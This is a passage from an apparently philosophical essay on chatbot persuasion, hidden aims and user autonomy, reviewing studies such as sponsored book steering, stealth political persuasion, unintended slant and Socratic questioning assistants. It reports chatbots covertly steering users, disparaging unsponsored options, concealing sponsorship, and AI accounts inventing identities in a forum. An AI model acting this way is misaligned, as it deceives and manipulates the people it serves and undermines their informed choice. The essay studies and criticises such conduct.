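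Both accounts can accommodate this, but they differ over what to call it. Susser and colleagues say the attempt to be covert is central to manipulation, but that, strictly speaking, a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware of what he is doing. Klenk reads them as making success part of the definition, so that the Trojan horse would have been only attempted manipulation if the Trojans had seen through it. The Greeks would have treated the Trojans no more honestly in that case.

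The objector is right that anyone who claims tailored chatbots are eroding people's capacity to decide for themselves needs evidence, and there is little in the personalization studies. Klenk and Hancock (2019), replying to Susser and colleagues, argue that only empirical testing can show that manipulative technology makes people lose autonomy. The parent who rolled her eyes did not lose any, but that does not settle whether the agency respected her.

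A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If one person in fifty moved by 20 points and nobody else moved, the average change would be 0.4 points. Sabour and colleagues found that participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful financial option. They examined several traits, so this could be a chance result, but a health agency should be most wary of exploiting people with less confidence in their own judgment.

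The small estimate helps the agency more than the objector. If personal profiles add so little, the agency can drop them with almost no weakening of its vaccination campaign, and the chatbot can still answer a parent's reasons in words she understands. Wei and colleagues similarly recommend that users should be able to turn off adaptation to bodily signals without losing the service, and that turning it off should remove both the data and the instructions for using it.

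## Aims the user cannot inspect

A parent can turn off every kind of personalization and still not know whether the health agency set up its chatbot to inform her or to raise the vaccination rate. With a leaflet, she can usually tell the aim from the agency's name and the headline on the front. In a chat she has only the replies to go on, and a reply written to persuade can look just like one written to inform.

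If the user can't find out a chatbot's aim, that may cancel the advantage of being able to answer back, in which case premise 4 would be false. But people mean several things by a chatbot's "aim", and some are easier to find out than others.

### Four things "aim" can mean

In the simplest sense, a system's aim is what the deployer told it to do. The HPV trial's system prompt contained an instruction to persuade parents, so anyone who read the prompt would know the aim in this sense. Users normally can't read it. The deployer can publish or describe the prompt, but users then have to take the deployer's word that the published prompt is the one in use.

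A chatbot's aim can also mean what its developer trained it to do. The developer might reward a model for accurate answers, answers that users rate highly, or longer conversations. A user can read whatever the developer has published about this, but neither she nor the health agency can check it. The agency might therefore be using a model whose training works against the agency's instructions.

Training can also leave a model with dispositions that nobody intended. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* gives the example of history. Language models predict text based on its frequency, so they tend to repeat the majority's account of events even if nobody at the company wanted to promote it. Calling this an "aim" stretches the word, but a reader whose opinions shift because of a slanted summary is no better off if the slant was accidental. She also won't find it documented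 if the developer hasn't noticed it.

Finally, what the system pursues in a particular conversation may differ from all of these. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments, it argued against the theories in some conversations. A user has better evidence about this kind of aim because she can read the conversation. She may notice that every reply comes back to booking an appointment. But if a chatbot recommends a thriller, she can't tell whether it would have recommended the same book if the publisher hadn't paid, because she never sees that other conversation.

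### Asking the chatbot

A user can ask a chatbot about its aims. A chatbot with a neutral prompt might reply that it is only there to help, but one instructed to hide a sponsor could say the same, so she can't tell from that reply which one she is using. She would learn something if the chatbot admitted to having a sponsor, but she can't count on that.

Even an honest answer from a model about its aims would be incomplete. A model can report its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it works from. It may have no such text about how training shaped it, and a disposition that nobody has noticed won't be described anywhere.

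### The argument from discounting

Why should it matter whether she knows the aim, if she can read the reasons for herself? A critic of chatbots can answer with this argument:

1. To weigh a speaker's reasons, a listener must be able to discount for his interests.
2. An advertisement's form shows what its author wants, so she can discount for it.
3. The form of a helpful-seeming chatbot doesn't show what the people behind it want.

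Therefore, she can weigh the reasons in an advertisement in a way that she can't weigh the chatbot's.

Suppose an impartial bookseller recommends 80% of the books a customer would enjoy and 20% of those she wouldn't. If she thought she had a 50% chance of enjoying a book, his recommendation should raise her estimate to 80%. If she knows a publisher pays him to recommend the book whatever he thinks of it, she should discount his recommendation entirely and keep her estimate at 50%. If she mistakes the paid bookseller for an impartial one, she will overestimate her chance of enjoying the book by 30 percentage points, even though she reasoned correctly from what she believed about him.

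His interests also change what his silence means. The paid bookseller's silence about the ending is no evidence that it is fine, whereas an impartial bookseller's silence would be some evidence, because he would probably mention the ending if he knew it was dreadful.

In marketing research, Friestad and Wright proposed a similar idea in 1994, the Persuasion Knowledge Model. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) explains that the model separates what a person believes about an attempt to influence her from the claims in the message. The paper also cites research in which consumers scrutinized a recommendation more closely when its commercial motive was easy to see. This supports premise 1 as a description of what people do, but people who scrutinize a claim may still discount it by too much or too little.

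Premise 2 is too favorable to advertisements. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, acknowledge that many people have trouble recognizing advertisements online. But they point out that an advertisement on a web page is at least separate from the rest of the page, so a user can scroll past it or use an ad blocker. In a chat, the same model answers the user's question, chooses the products and describes them.

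Premise 3 is more plausible for some chatbots than for others. It is most plausible for a general assistant that people consult about everything from rashes to mortgages. A chatbot on a shoe company's website, by contrast, has a fairly obvious purpose. The health agency's chatbot falls in between, since parents can guess that the agency favors vaccination but may not guess that it told the chatbot to persuade them.

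### Doctors have hidden motives too

Human motives are often hidden too. The parent can't inspect her doctor's motives, and he may not realize that a drug company's free lunches have improved his opinion of its products. If she can still weigh his advice, perhaps she can also weigh an AI's advice without reading its system prompt.

A patient can instead rely on her doctor's track record and on some ways to hold him to account. She may have known him for ten years, her sister may be his patient too, and a medical board can take away his license. His character is also unlikely to change suddenly, whereas a company can change a chatbot's behavior from one week to the next.

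Two audits from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) found a rapid change of this kind. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 people who questioned ChatGPT from their own accounts in the last days before the US midterm elections. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. About a week after the election, the researchers had 167 people ask whom they should have voted for, given some priority such as the cost of childcare. ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). Before the election, 78% of its answers to such questions had cited an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, and afterwards none did. Anyone who had learned in October what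 to expect from ChatGPT would therefore have been slightly out of date by mid-November. The change may still be sensible, because advice about a finished election can't affect the result, and the wording of the questions had also changed.

The chatbot does have an advantage over the doctor. Researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times and look for a pattern, which no doctor would agree to. A chatbot can therefore have a track record, but the user needs someone else to compile it and keep it current.

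### Whether reasons can be judged on their merits

The strength of a reason does not depend on who offers it. A sound trial result supports the HPV vaccine equally whether a parent learns of it from a nurse or from a company that sells the vaccine. On this view, the parent should ignore the speaker's interests and judge what he says.

A proof in geometry contains everything a reader needs to judge it, but most decisions depend on how several considerations compare. A speaker who chooses which ones to present can control the comparison without saying anything false. AIhub's *ai chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), an article on two studies of political persuasion, includes the remark that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Costello and colleagues had an AI promote conspiracy theories and found that people don't reliably notice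 even when the claims are false.

The parent can ask what has been left out, which is a real advantage of dialogue over the advertisement. But she has to suspect an omission before she asks, and the completeness of the reply will depend on the same hidden aim.

### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

Salvi and colleagues tested how well people cope with a hidden commercial aim. They had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one from a catalog of 5,495 titles, and participants expected to receive their choice. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

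One group used an ordinary search page. The others talked with a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
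|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Steered people toward them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with disclosure | Did the same, after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | Steered people toward them while hiding that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

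Replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference by itself. The large increase came when the researchers instructed the model to persuade. The five models produced similar results, so choosing a different company's model would not have protected anyone.

Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive, because the model used some of its techniques less. Yet people still chose sponsored books far more often than with placement alone, and only 14.6% reported any bias. Those who noticed bias usually named the right book, which suggests that the difficulty is in becoming suspicious at all.

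The models praised sponsored books and often embellished, but they seldom made things up. They also talked down unsponsored books. They gave caveats and warnings about these books more often than about sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points in the ordinary persuasion version, and flat, perfunctory descriptions more often by 42 points. Conversations with more of this lopsided treatment were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics in response to each person.

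It may nevertheless explain why the disclosure helped so little. A customer who sees the word "Sponsored" can discount the praise for that book. But the unlabeled book beside it may have received a dull description only because nobody paid to promote it, and she cannot know what a fair description would have been.

The disclosure lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. It may have had some real effect, since Salvi and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points. They also ran the version with disclosure in February 2026 and the one without it in January, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. Even so, most people who knew the chatbot would promote some of the books chose one of those books. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

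After choosing a book, participants could exchange it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion versions. The drop after the search was 1.2 points and not statistically significant.

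Because the rates before the reveal were similar, Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. This is possible, but most people in every version preferred a dollar to the book, so the conviction can't have been very strong. The books also came from readers' lists of the best titles of the decade, so participants had little to regret. In other respects the experiment may exaggerate the danger, because the researchers asked people not to look up the books elsewhere, and someone buying a car would probably take more care.

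### Eight weeks of hidden argument

When a shopper asks for a recommendation, a sponsored chatbot can use every reply to sell, but in ordinary use a chatbot with a political aim has to wait for the subject to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) studied the political case with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and a third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

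The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

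This is good news about elections, and it fits a more general pattern. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared outside them. But the experiment varied the amount of argument as well as the openness of the aim, so the result doesn't mean that hiding an aim makes persuasion weak. The overt conversation was about the policy throughout, while the stealth chatbot could argue only when a user happened to raise it. Someone who spent the eight weeks asking about recipes and spreadsheets would have seen no arguments about the policy.

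The contrast with the book experiment suggests that a hidden aim matters most where people seek advice on the thing the deployer wants to influence, as a parent does when using the health agency's chatbot.

The small effect doesn't excuse the stealth either, any more than losing the argument excused the man who read his wife's diary.

### Slant that nobody ordered

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied how AI-written text influences opinions when the AI isn't told to persuade. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that called for courses on the history and culture of students of color. The researchers either took the accounts from Wikipedia or had GPT-4o write them with a liberal framing, a conservative framing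 or no assigned slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. After reading each account, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), and readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57. Deliberate liberal framing raised the average to 3.67, and conservative framing lowered it to 3.36. The unintended slant in the default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberate liberal framing.

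The difference of a tenth of a point is small and was not significant within any one political group. The comparison doesn't show which account was fairer, because Wikipedia's editors have their own opinions. But it shows that a prompt that doesn't ask for persuasion can still produce text that shifts readers' opinions. Publishing that prompt would reveal only that it gave GPT-4o the role of a historian and teacher.

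These summaries were one-way messages, so the problem isn't limited to dialogue. But a fixed summary is easier to criticize because every reader gets the same words. CITP Blog's pre-election audit found a slant that varied with the user. Each participant asked ChatGPT the same questions twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more toward the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since their tone and sources hardly changed. In the follow-up after the election, the lean was less clear and could have been due to chance.

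AI can also remove slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that the browsers' summaries of news articles were generally less biased than the articles. But some summaries added slant. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. A reader who never opens the article can't tell whether the summary has removed a slant or added one.

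### Telling people that they face an AI

The most familiar remedy is to tell people they are talking to a machine. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, political campaigns in the 2026 midterms used chatbots to text voters, and in most US states they did not have to disclose this. One firm sent more than 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations.

Marchegiani argues in a prize essay for the University of Oxford that concealing the AI reduces a user's autonomy. She offers two tests for whether a false belief does this. Under the intentions test, a false belief reduces autonomy if it cuts the link between what a person does and what she means to do, as when someone boards a train to Cambridge believing it goes to Oxford. Under the materiality test, which comes from the law on informed consent, it does so if a reasonable person in her position would take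 the missing information into account.

A dialogue can fail both tests if the user mistakes the chatbot for a human. In Marchegiani's example, Smith patiently answers a help desk chatbot's questions because she doesn't want to offend the person she thinks is on the other end. She also discloses more about herself than she otherwise might, partly because she expects a human to forget the details. Marchegiani cites a sales experiment in which telling customers that they were dealing with a chatbot cut sales by 80%, so the information evidently mattered to many of them.

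Labeling a written argument as the work of an AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI-written policy arguments. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports that the arguments moved 1,601 Americans by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no meaningful difference between messages attributed to an AI, messages attributed to a human expert, and unlabeled ones. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it. People may care whether they are talking to an AI without thinking that its arguments are worse.

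A label that identifies a sender as an AI does not disclose the sender's aim. A voter who learns that a text came from an AI still needs to know that a campaign sent it, and a parent who knows that an agency's chatbot is a program may still think it is neutral.

Users can be unaware of much more than the fact that they are talking to an AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes a field experiment in which 34 AI-run accounts posted over 1,500 comments in an online forum over four months. The accounts tailored their arguments to users' apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and invented identities and experiences for themselves. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended. Disclosing that some accounts were automated would have addressed only part of the complaint, because nobody had agreed to be profiled or persuaded.

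### Telling people what it is for

Disclosing the aim gives people the information that the discounting argument requires, but its measured effect varies between experiments. Disclosure had little detectable effect in the book experiment, and in *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, it did not clearly weaken the debunking of conspiracy theories.

The strongest contrary result comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a preprint on two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A language model tried to change each participant's view on a political topic. Some participants first read a few sentences warning that such models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warnings cut attitude change by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) but had no significant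 effect on general trust in AI.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue. This had no detectable additional effect, perhaps because the model's side soon became obvious. Knowing that a speaker can be selective may matter more than knowing his conclusion. This would help explain why a "Sponsored" label did less, since it identified the favored books without indicating that the chatbot would neglect the rest. However, the two studies differ in many other ways, and choosing a novel is quite different from revising a political opinion.

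UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes another experiment, in which about 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from an AI that favored one side. Their opinions moved toward the AI's position, more than when they saw similar suggestions as static text. Warning them about the bias, before or after the task, didn't reduce the shift. One possible explanation is that people who write a sentence with an AI's help may come to regard it as their own thought, which would make it hard to discount.

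The timing of a disclosure may also matter. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people seldom detected manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less when a warning came at the moment they needed it. A health agency could therefore repeat its disclosure just before the chatbot offers to book an appointment.

### Publishing the instructions and checking the results

If a deployer publishes the system prompt, users can learn much more than they could from a label. The parent could check whether the chatbot is instructed to persuade her and whether it must mention side effects. Few parents would read the prompt, but a journalist or a patients' group could read it for them. The HPV researchers published their prompts in a journal article, which helps other researchers but does little for the parents who took part.

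Reading a model's prompt doesn't show how the model was trained. Developers can address that in a behavior specification, a document describing how a company wants its models to behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published one for its Claude models called a constitution. If a company promises in such a document that its models won't steer users toward a hidden goal, critics can hold it to the promise. But the document describes the behavior the company is aiming for, and training may have produced something different, including a slant that the company doesn't know about and so can't disclose.

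Someone therefore has to test what the chatbot does. Salvi and colleagues call for independent audits of system prompts and model behavior. They also suggest separating the part of a system that recommends products from the part that earns money. If the company could show that it had done this, users would not have to discount its recommendations at all.

Auditors need to test the product people use, but many send questions to a model through a programming interface, without the product's memory and other features. CITP Blog worked in participants' own accounts, which allowed it to find a slant that depended on the user. A weakness of its method is that two AI models rated the slant of the answers, and one of them came from OpenAI, the company under audit. The researchers also describe both sets of results as preliminary.

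Audits of this kind examine averages, but the parent needs to know about her own conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) proposes an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics to the user. In the evaluation, participants say in their own words what they think the chatbot was trying to achieve, then learn about its hidden incentive and reassess its advice. This is a more demanding test of transparency than asking whether they saw a label.

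### Agreeing to be persuaded

A warning may support people's autonomy even if they choose sponsored books nearly as often after seeing it. The purpose of disclosure can be to give people the chance to decide whether to be persuaded at all, as well as to make persuasion weaker.

Marchegiani's two tests can apply to aims as well as to identities. Suppose the parent opens the chat to learn about side effects, but the agency has set up the chatbot to get her to book an appointment. She is then mistaken about the purpose of the conversation, even if every fact she hears is true. A reasonable parent would probably want to know this purpose before spending ten minutes in the chat. If the agency tells her and she stays, she has chosen to listen to an advocate, though the chatbot may still change her mind just as much.

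An unchanged effect therefore has two possible explanations. The user may have allowed for the chatbot's aim and found its reasons good anyway, in which case her autonomy is intact. Or she may have known the aim but been unable to use that knowledge because she couldn't see what the chatbot had left out. The book experiment gives some support to the second. Participants who had read the warning and seen the labels were as likely as the others to give up their book after the debriefing, which suggests that the disclosure hadn't told them everything that mattered to them. However, the debriefing also described the study as being about manipulation, which may have led some participants to give up their book.

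A large reduction is no easier to interpret. The participants whose attitude change fell by half in Orchinik and Rand's experiments may have rejected weak arguments, or they may have discounted weak and sound arguments equally. Orchinik and Rand say future work should try to make people more discerning rather than more skeptical in general. An experimenter could test whether a warning does this by giving it to people who then hear either accurate or misleading arguments. If it does, it should reduce attitude change mainly among those who hear the misleading ones.

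Consent also requires an alternative. If a parent has to accept a sales pitch to ask about side effects, clicking "I understand" is weak consent. The agency could instead open the chat by letting her choose between having her questions answered and hearing the case for vaccination, and write a separate prompt for each. A parent who chooses to hear the case has agreed to hear one side, but not to learn less about the risks. If she asks how common fainting is after the injection, the agency still owes her a full answer.

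## Chatbots that ask questions instead of arguing

The health agency could offer the parent a third kind of conversation, in which the chatbot mostly asks what she thinks and why. If the reasons come from her, the chatbot makes fewer claims for her to discount, and her conclusion seems more likely to be her own. This is the form of AI dialogue closest to the midwifery that Plato's Socrates claimed to practise, so it should be a strong case for premise 3 if the questions help people reason without steering them.

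### A Socratic assistant

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes a program that would help people make moral decisions by questioning them. The paper contrasts it with two other designs. In one, the machine decides what is right and people obey. In the other, a person ranks her values, the machine works out what they imply, and she accepts or rejects its recommendation. Lara and Deckers object that she never has to understand how her values led to the recommendation. If the machine stopped working, she might decide no better than she did before using it.

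Lara and Deckers's own assistant would start without a list of values. The user would propose a solution, and the assistant would ask whether the facts support it, what she means by her key words and whether her conclusion follows. It could also use sensors to warn her that she is too tired or hungry to think well. The user would make the final decision. Lara and Deckers claim that this would increase her autonomy by removing limitations that keep her from finding the right answer herself. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* later expanded the idea into a conversational bot called SocrAI.

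Suppose the parent says she will refuse the vaccine because it is unnatural. The assistant might ask what she means by "unnatural" and whether she would refuse antibiotics for the same reason. She might drop the objection, or realize that her real objection is to giving medicine to a healthy child. Either way, she would understand her own view better.

The main criticism comes from Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*. They think the proposal for a Socratic assistant points in the right direction but overlooks that people have improved their moral views by debating one another, in speech and in books. They would replace the single assistant with several AI interlocutors, each trained in a tradition such as Stoicism or Buddhism and each with its own point of view. A user could then attack the Stoic interlocutor's position, which she could not do with a Socratic assistant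 that takes no position of its own.

Volkman and Gabriels also doubt that anyone knows enough about morality to build a neutral helper. For example, Lara and Deckers require the assistant to question a user who defends one action because it makes everyone happier and another because it respects people whatever the consequences. It should ask her for a further criterion that reconciles the two. But philosophers disagree about whether such a criterion must exist. A user who thinks, like Beauchamp and Childress, that different considerations can outweigh each other in different cases may not have one. An assistant that keeps asking for one treats her view as a mistake, even though Lara and Deckers want the assistant to favor no ethical theory.

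### Seven minutes of questions before a discussion

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT tested a chatbot of roughly this kind in a study of 1,173 Americans. Each was assigned a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people on Medicaid (public health coverage for people with low incomes) to work or study, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7, then spent seven minutes either talking with the chatbot, doing a written exercise or watching an unrelated video. Finally, they discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in 391 groups of three, with others who had done the same activity.

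The chatbot users and the writers saw the same three questions: "What is your view, and what is the main consideration behind it?", "What do you know, not know and assume?" and "How might someone who disagrees with you argue?" The chatbot's system prompt prohibited it from persuading participants, praising their views or trying to make them less extreme. It had to keep its replies to two or three sentences and could ask a question only if the answer would deepen the person's thinking. It could raise one opposing consideration but not a series.

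Li and colleagues measured discussion quality with their version of the Discourse Quality Index. A language model scored every relevant message on seven dimensions, and each group's result was the average of its messages' total scores. For level of justification, for example, a bare "I'm against it" gets 0 and a message with two complete reasons gets 3.

Groups that had talked with the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or done the written exercise (d = 0.27). The d value is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and values near 0.3 are fairly small. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with an expected 50% if the chatbot made no difference. The written exercise had no detectable effect.

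This is one of the most useful comparisons for premise 2 because, unlike most of the persuasion experiments, it gave both groups equal time. The writers had the same questions and the same seven minutes, but nobody replied to what they wrote. The match isn't perfect, because the chatbot could mention an opposing argument that a writer had to think of alone. The outcome also differs from the one premise 2 requires, since a good contribution to a group discussion doesn't prove that the speaker's own opinion is well founded.

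The scoring has some weaknesses. Gemma 4, a Google model, both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favored the kinds of reasoning it had encouraged. A second Google model's scores for the groups correlated with Gemma's at 0.88. Human raters' total scores for 108 messages correlated with Gemma's at 0.70, but their scores on respect for groups correlated at only 0.05, partly because most messages received the same score. Explicit praise for opposing arguments also raises a score, and people can offer such praise out of politeness.

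### The role of disagreement

The improvement appeared in the 303 groups whose members had started on opposing sides, where the chatbot groups outscored the video groups by d = 0.38. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the difference was close to zero (d = 0.04). This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that disagreement makes discussion useful. Someone who has already thought about how an opponent might argue can use that preparation when she meets one.

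The evidence that disagreement matters is weaker than those two figures suggest. The estimate for the one-sided groups is so imprecise that their true improvement could be as large as the divided groups'. The mix of topics also differed between the two kinds of group. More than half of the groups discussing public broadcasting were one-sided, compared with about a sixth of those discussing facial recognition.

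Before the discussions, people who had talked with the chatbot reported slightly more empathy with their opponents than the writers did (d = 0.15), and a slightly better understanding of their opponents' reasons (d = 0.17). But the writers were more likely to admit they lacked some knowledge about the policy (about 42%, compared with 22% of chatbot users). Li and colleagues suggest that this is because every writer had to answer a question about what they didn't know, while the chatbot chose when to raise it. After the exercise, the writers also held slightly more extreme views than the people who had watched the video.

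### Early changes of mind

The chatbot had instructions not to change anyone's opinion, but more people changed their minds after talking with it than after the other activities.

| | Chatbot | Written exercise | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Moved between support, neutrality and opposition before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
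| Average change before the discussion (points) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from start to finish (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

By the end of the experiment, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount. Those who had watched the video moved 0.70 points during the discussion, compared with 0.55 for the chatbot users. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people some of the benefit of a discussion in advance.

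The researchers also worry that the early shift could have come from "undesirable AI steering" rather than from people weighing other perspectives. They take the equal totals as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer anyone. But, as with the debunking conversations, the size of a change doesn't show what caused it.

Opinions also moved in the same average direction in all three conditions, which is more reassuring. But this result covers the whole experiment, including ten minutes with two other people who might have corrected any push from the chatbot. A parent who talks to the agency's chatbot at night and then books or cancels an appointment gets no such correction. Li and colleagues warn that a carefully neutral chatbot could steer opinion on other policies, and they call for published prompts and further audits.

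### What remains without the AI

Lara and Deckers worried about what a user could do if the machine stopped working. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, examined this with a chatbot that argued. They gave GPT-4o web search and a prompt adapted from the conspiracy-debunking experiments. Sixty-seven people completed the study, which had three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each item with the chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Then they judged new items without help.

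With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average. But when they judged new items without it right after the conversations, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was in judging fake items.

This may mean that people came to depend on the chatbot, as Rani and colleagues suggest, but the study had no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI. Participants could also have grown tired or bored, or the later items could have been harder. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that people learned nothing lasting than that they lost a skill. Some thought they had learned a good deal. About 27% began as skeptics and ended with more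 confidence in the AI, and one of them reported learning from it to check several sources.

These studies don't establish both that arguing creates dependence and that asking questions builds skill. Li and colleagues' results can't support the claim about asking, because they measured discussions that took place minutes after the questions and involved a different task. Rani and colleagues found a hint that asking builds skill. When they classified what the chatbot had done in each conversation, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy on fake items during the conversation and higher accuracy afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047). But this was one of many correlations they calculated. Guiding questions were even more strongly correlated with accuracy before the chatbot had helped (r = 0.46), so people who were already good at the task may have had conversations with more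 questions in them.

An earlier result supports questions more directly. Li and colleagues cite *Don't just tell me, ask me*, a 2023 paper by a team including Danry, who also co-led the study of news items. It reports that people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it gave causal explanations. An AI using questions might ask the parent, "If one girl collapsed after an injection, does that show the injection caused it?" An ordinary explanation would tell her that it doesn't, while the question leaves her to draw that conclusion herself. The finding does not show whether people could still judge logic as well weeks later.

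### How questions steer

The AI would have chosen the question about the girl who collapsed because it has an obvious right answer. So a question can help by leading someone to a conclusion.

Lara and Deckers's sample questions vary a good deal in how much they presuppose. "What makes you think that?" presupposes almost nothing. But if the assistant asks, "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?", the user concedes that it has none whether she answers yes or no. To disagree, she has to reject the question itself, which is harder than rejecting a plain statement. In another sample question, the assistant asks whether she knows that her value is not a common one. This pressures her by appealing to majority opinion, which Socrates refused to rely on when he argued with Polus.

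An open question can also steer people, because it directs their attention. The agency's chatbot could ask the parent, "What worries you about the vaccine?" or "What would you most like to protect your daughter from?" She could answer both honestly, and neither contains a false assumption. But the first would probably leave her thinking about her worries, and the second about cancer.

One conversation that Li and colleagues print shows how hard it can be to tell steering from help. The participant mildly supported the Medicaid work requirement, on the principle that people who receive government help should contribute to society, but could not say how the rule would work in practice. After the participant said that health is the greatest source of wealth, the chatbot pointed out that people may need to be healthy to work and asked how this fitted with the principle. The participant found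 the reasoning somewhat circular, later told the group that the policy might be unfair to people with health problems, and ended up neutral.

The chatbot based its question on the participant's own remark, and the participant drew the conclusion. But the chatbot could have asked instead about people who are able to work and choose not to, which might have strengthened the participant's support. The question it did ask left out the policy's exemption for people with certified disabilities or medical frailty, which was in the briefing. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to change the participant's mind, but a deployer who wanted to do so could have written the same question.

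Questions can change opinions, as GPT-4's interviews did in experiments by Argyle and colleagues, and people may find it harder to allow for a questioner's aims than an advocate's. An advocate's claims show which side he is on, but a listener answers a question in her own words and may forget who led her to the answer. Lara and Deckers see this as an advantage. They expect people to be prouder of a decision that is "completely theirs", and they think the assistant they propose would persuade people better than a human could. They even suggest giving it a personality similar to the user's so that she trusts it more. This is fine if the questions lead her to good reasons, but a company could use the same methods to sell her something.

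A chatbot has to choose what to ask, so demanding that its questions be neutral is too strict. A fairer standard is whether the user can challenge its questions. If the parent asks, "Why do you want to know that?", the chatbot should tell her what point it is trying to make, so that she can dispute it. She should also be able to check the conclusion a question leads to, as the slave boy could when Socrates asked him to count the half-squares. And the chatbot should be just as ready to raise considerations on the other side. She can't check that from her own conversation, but an auditor could, by giving the chatbot opposite opinions and comparing its questions.

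### When someone wants an answer

If the parent asks how common fainting is after the injection and the chatbot replies, "What have you heard about fainting?", she has reason to be annoyed. She can't work out the figure by reflecting on her values, and she can't weigh a risk without knowing its size. Beauchamp and Childress's positive duty to disclose information applies here. A doctor who answered the same question with another question would fail in that duty, even if he meant well.

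Li and colleagues instructed their chatbot to respond to factual questions by suggesting a search, with replies such as "That's worth looking up." This was reasonable in the experiment, because the model had no web access and participants knew that the task was to reflect. A larger share of chatbot users than of other participants looked for outside information. But these reasons don't justify a health agency's chatbot withholding the fainting figure when its source material includes it.

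Answering with a question is more respectful when the parent asks what she should do. The answer depends partly on what she cares about, which the chatbot doesn't know, so "What is making this hard to decide?" could help them both. If she replies and asks again, the chatbot should answer. She may want to know what the agency recommends, and a chatbot that keeps asking how she feels is withholding a recommendation already printed on the front of the leaflet.

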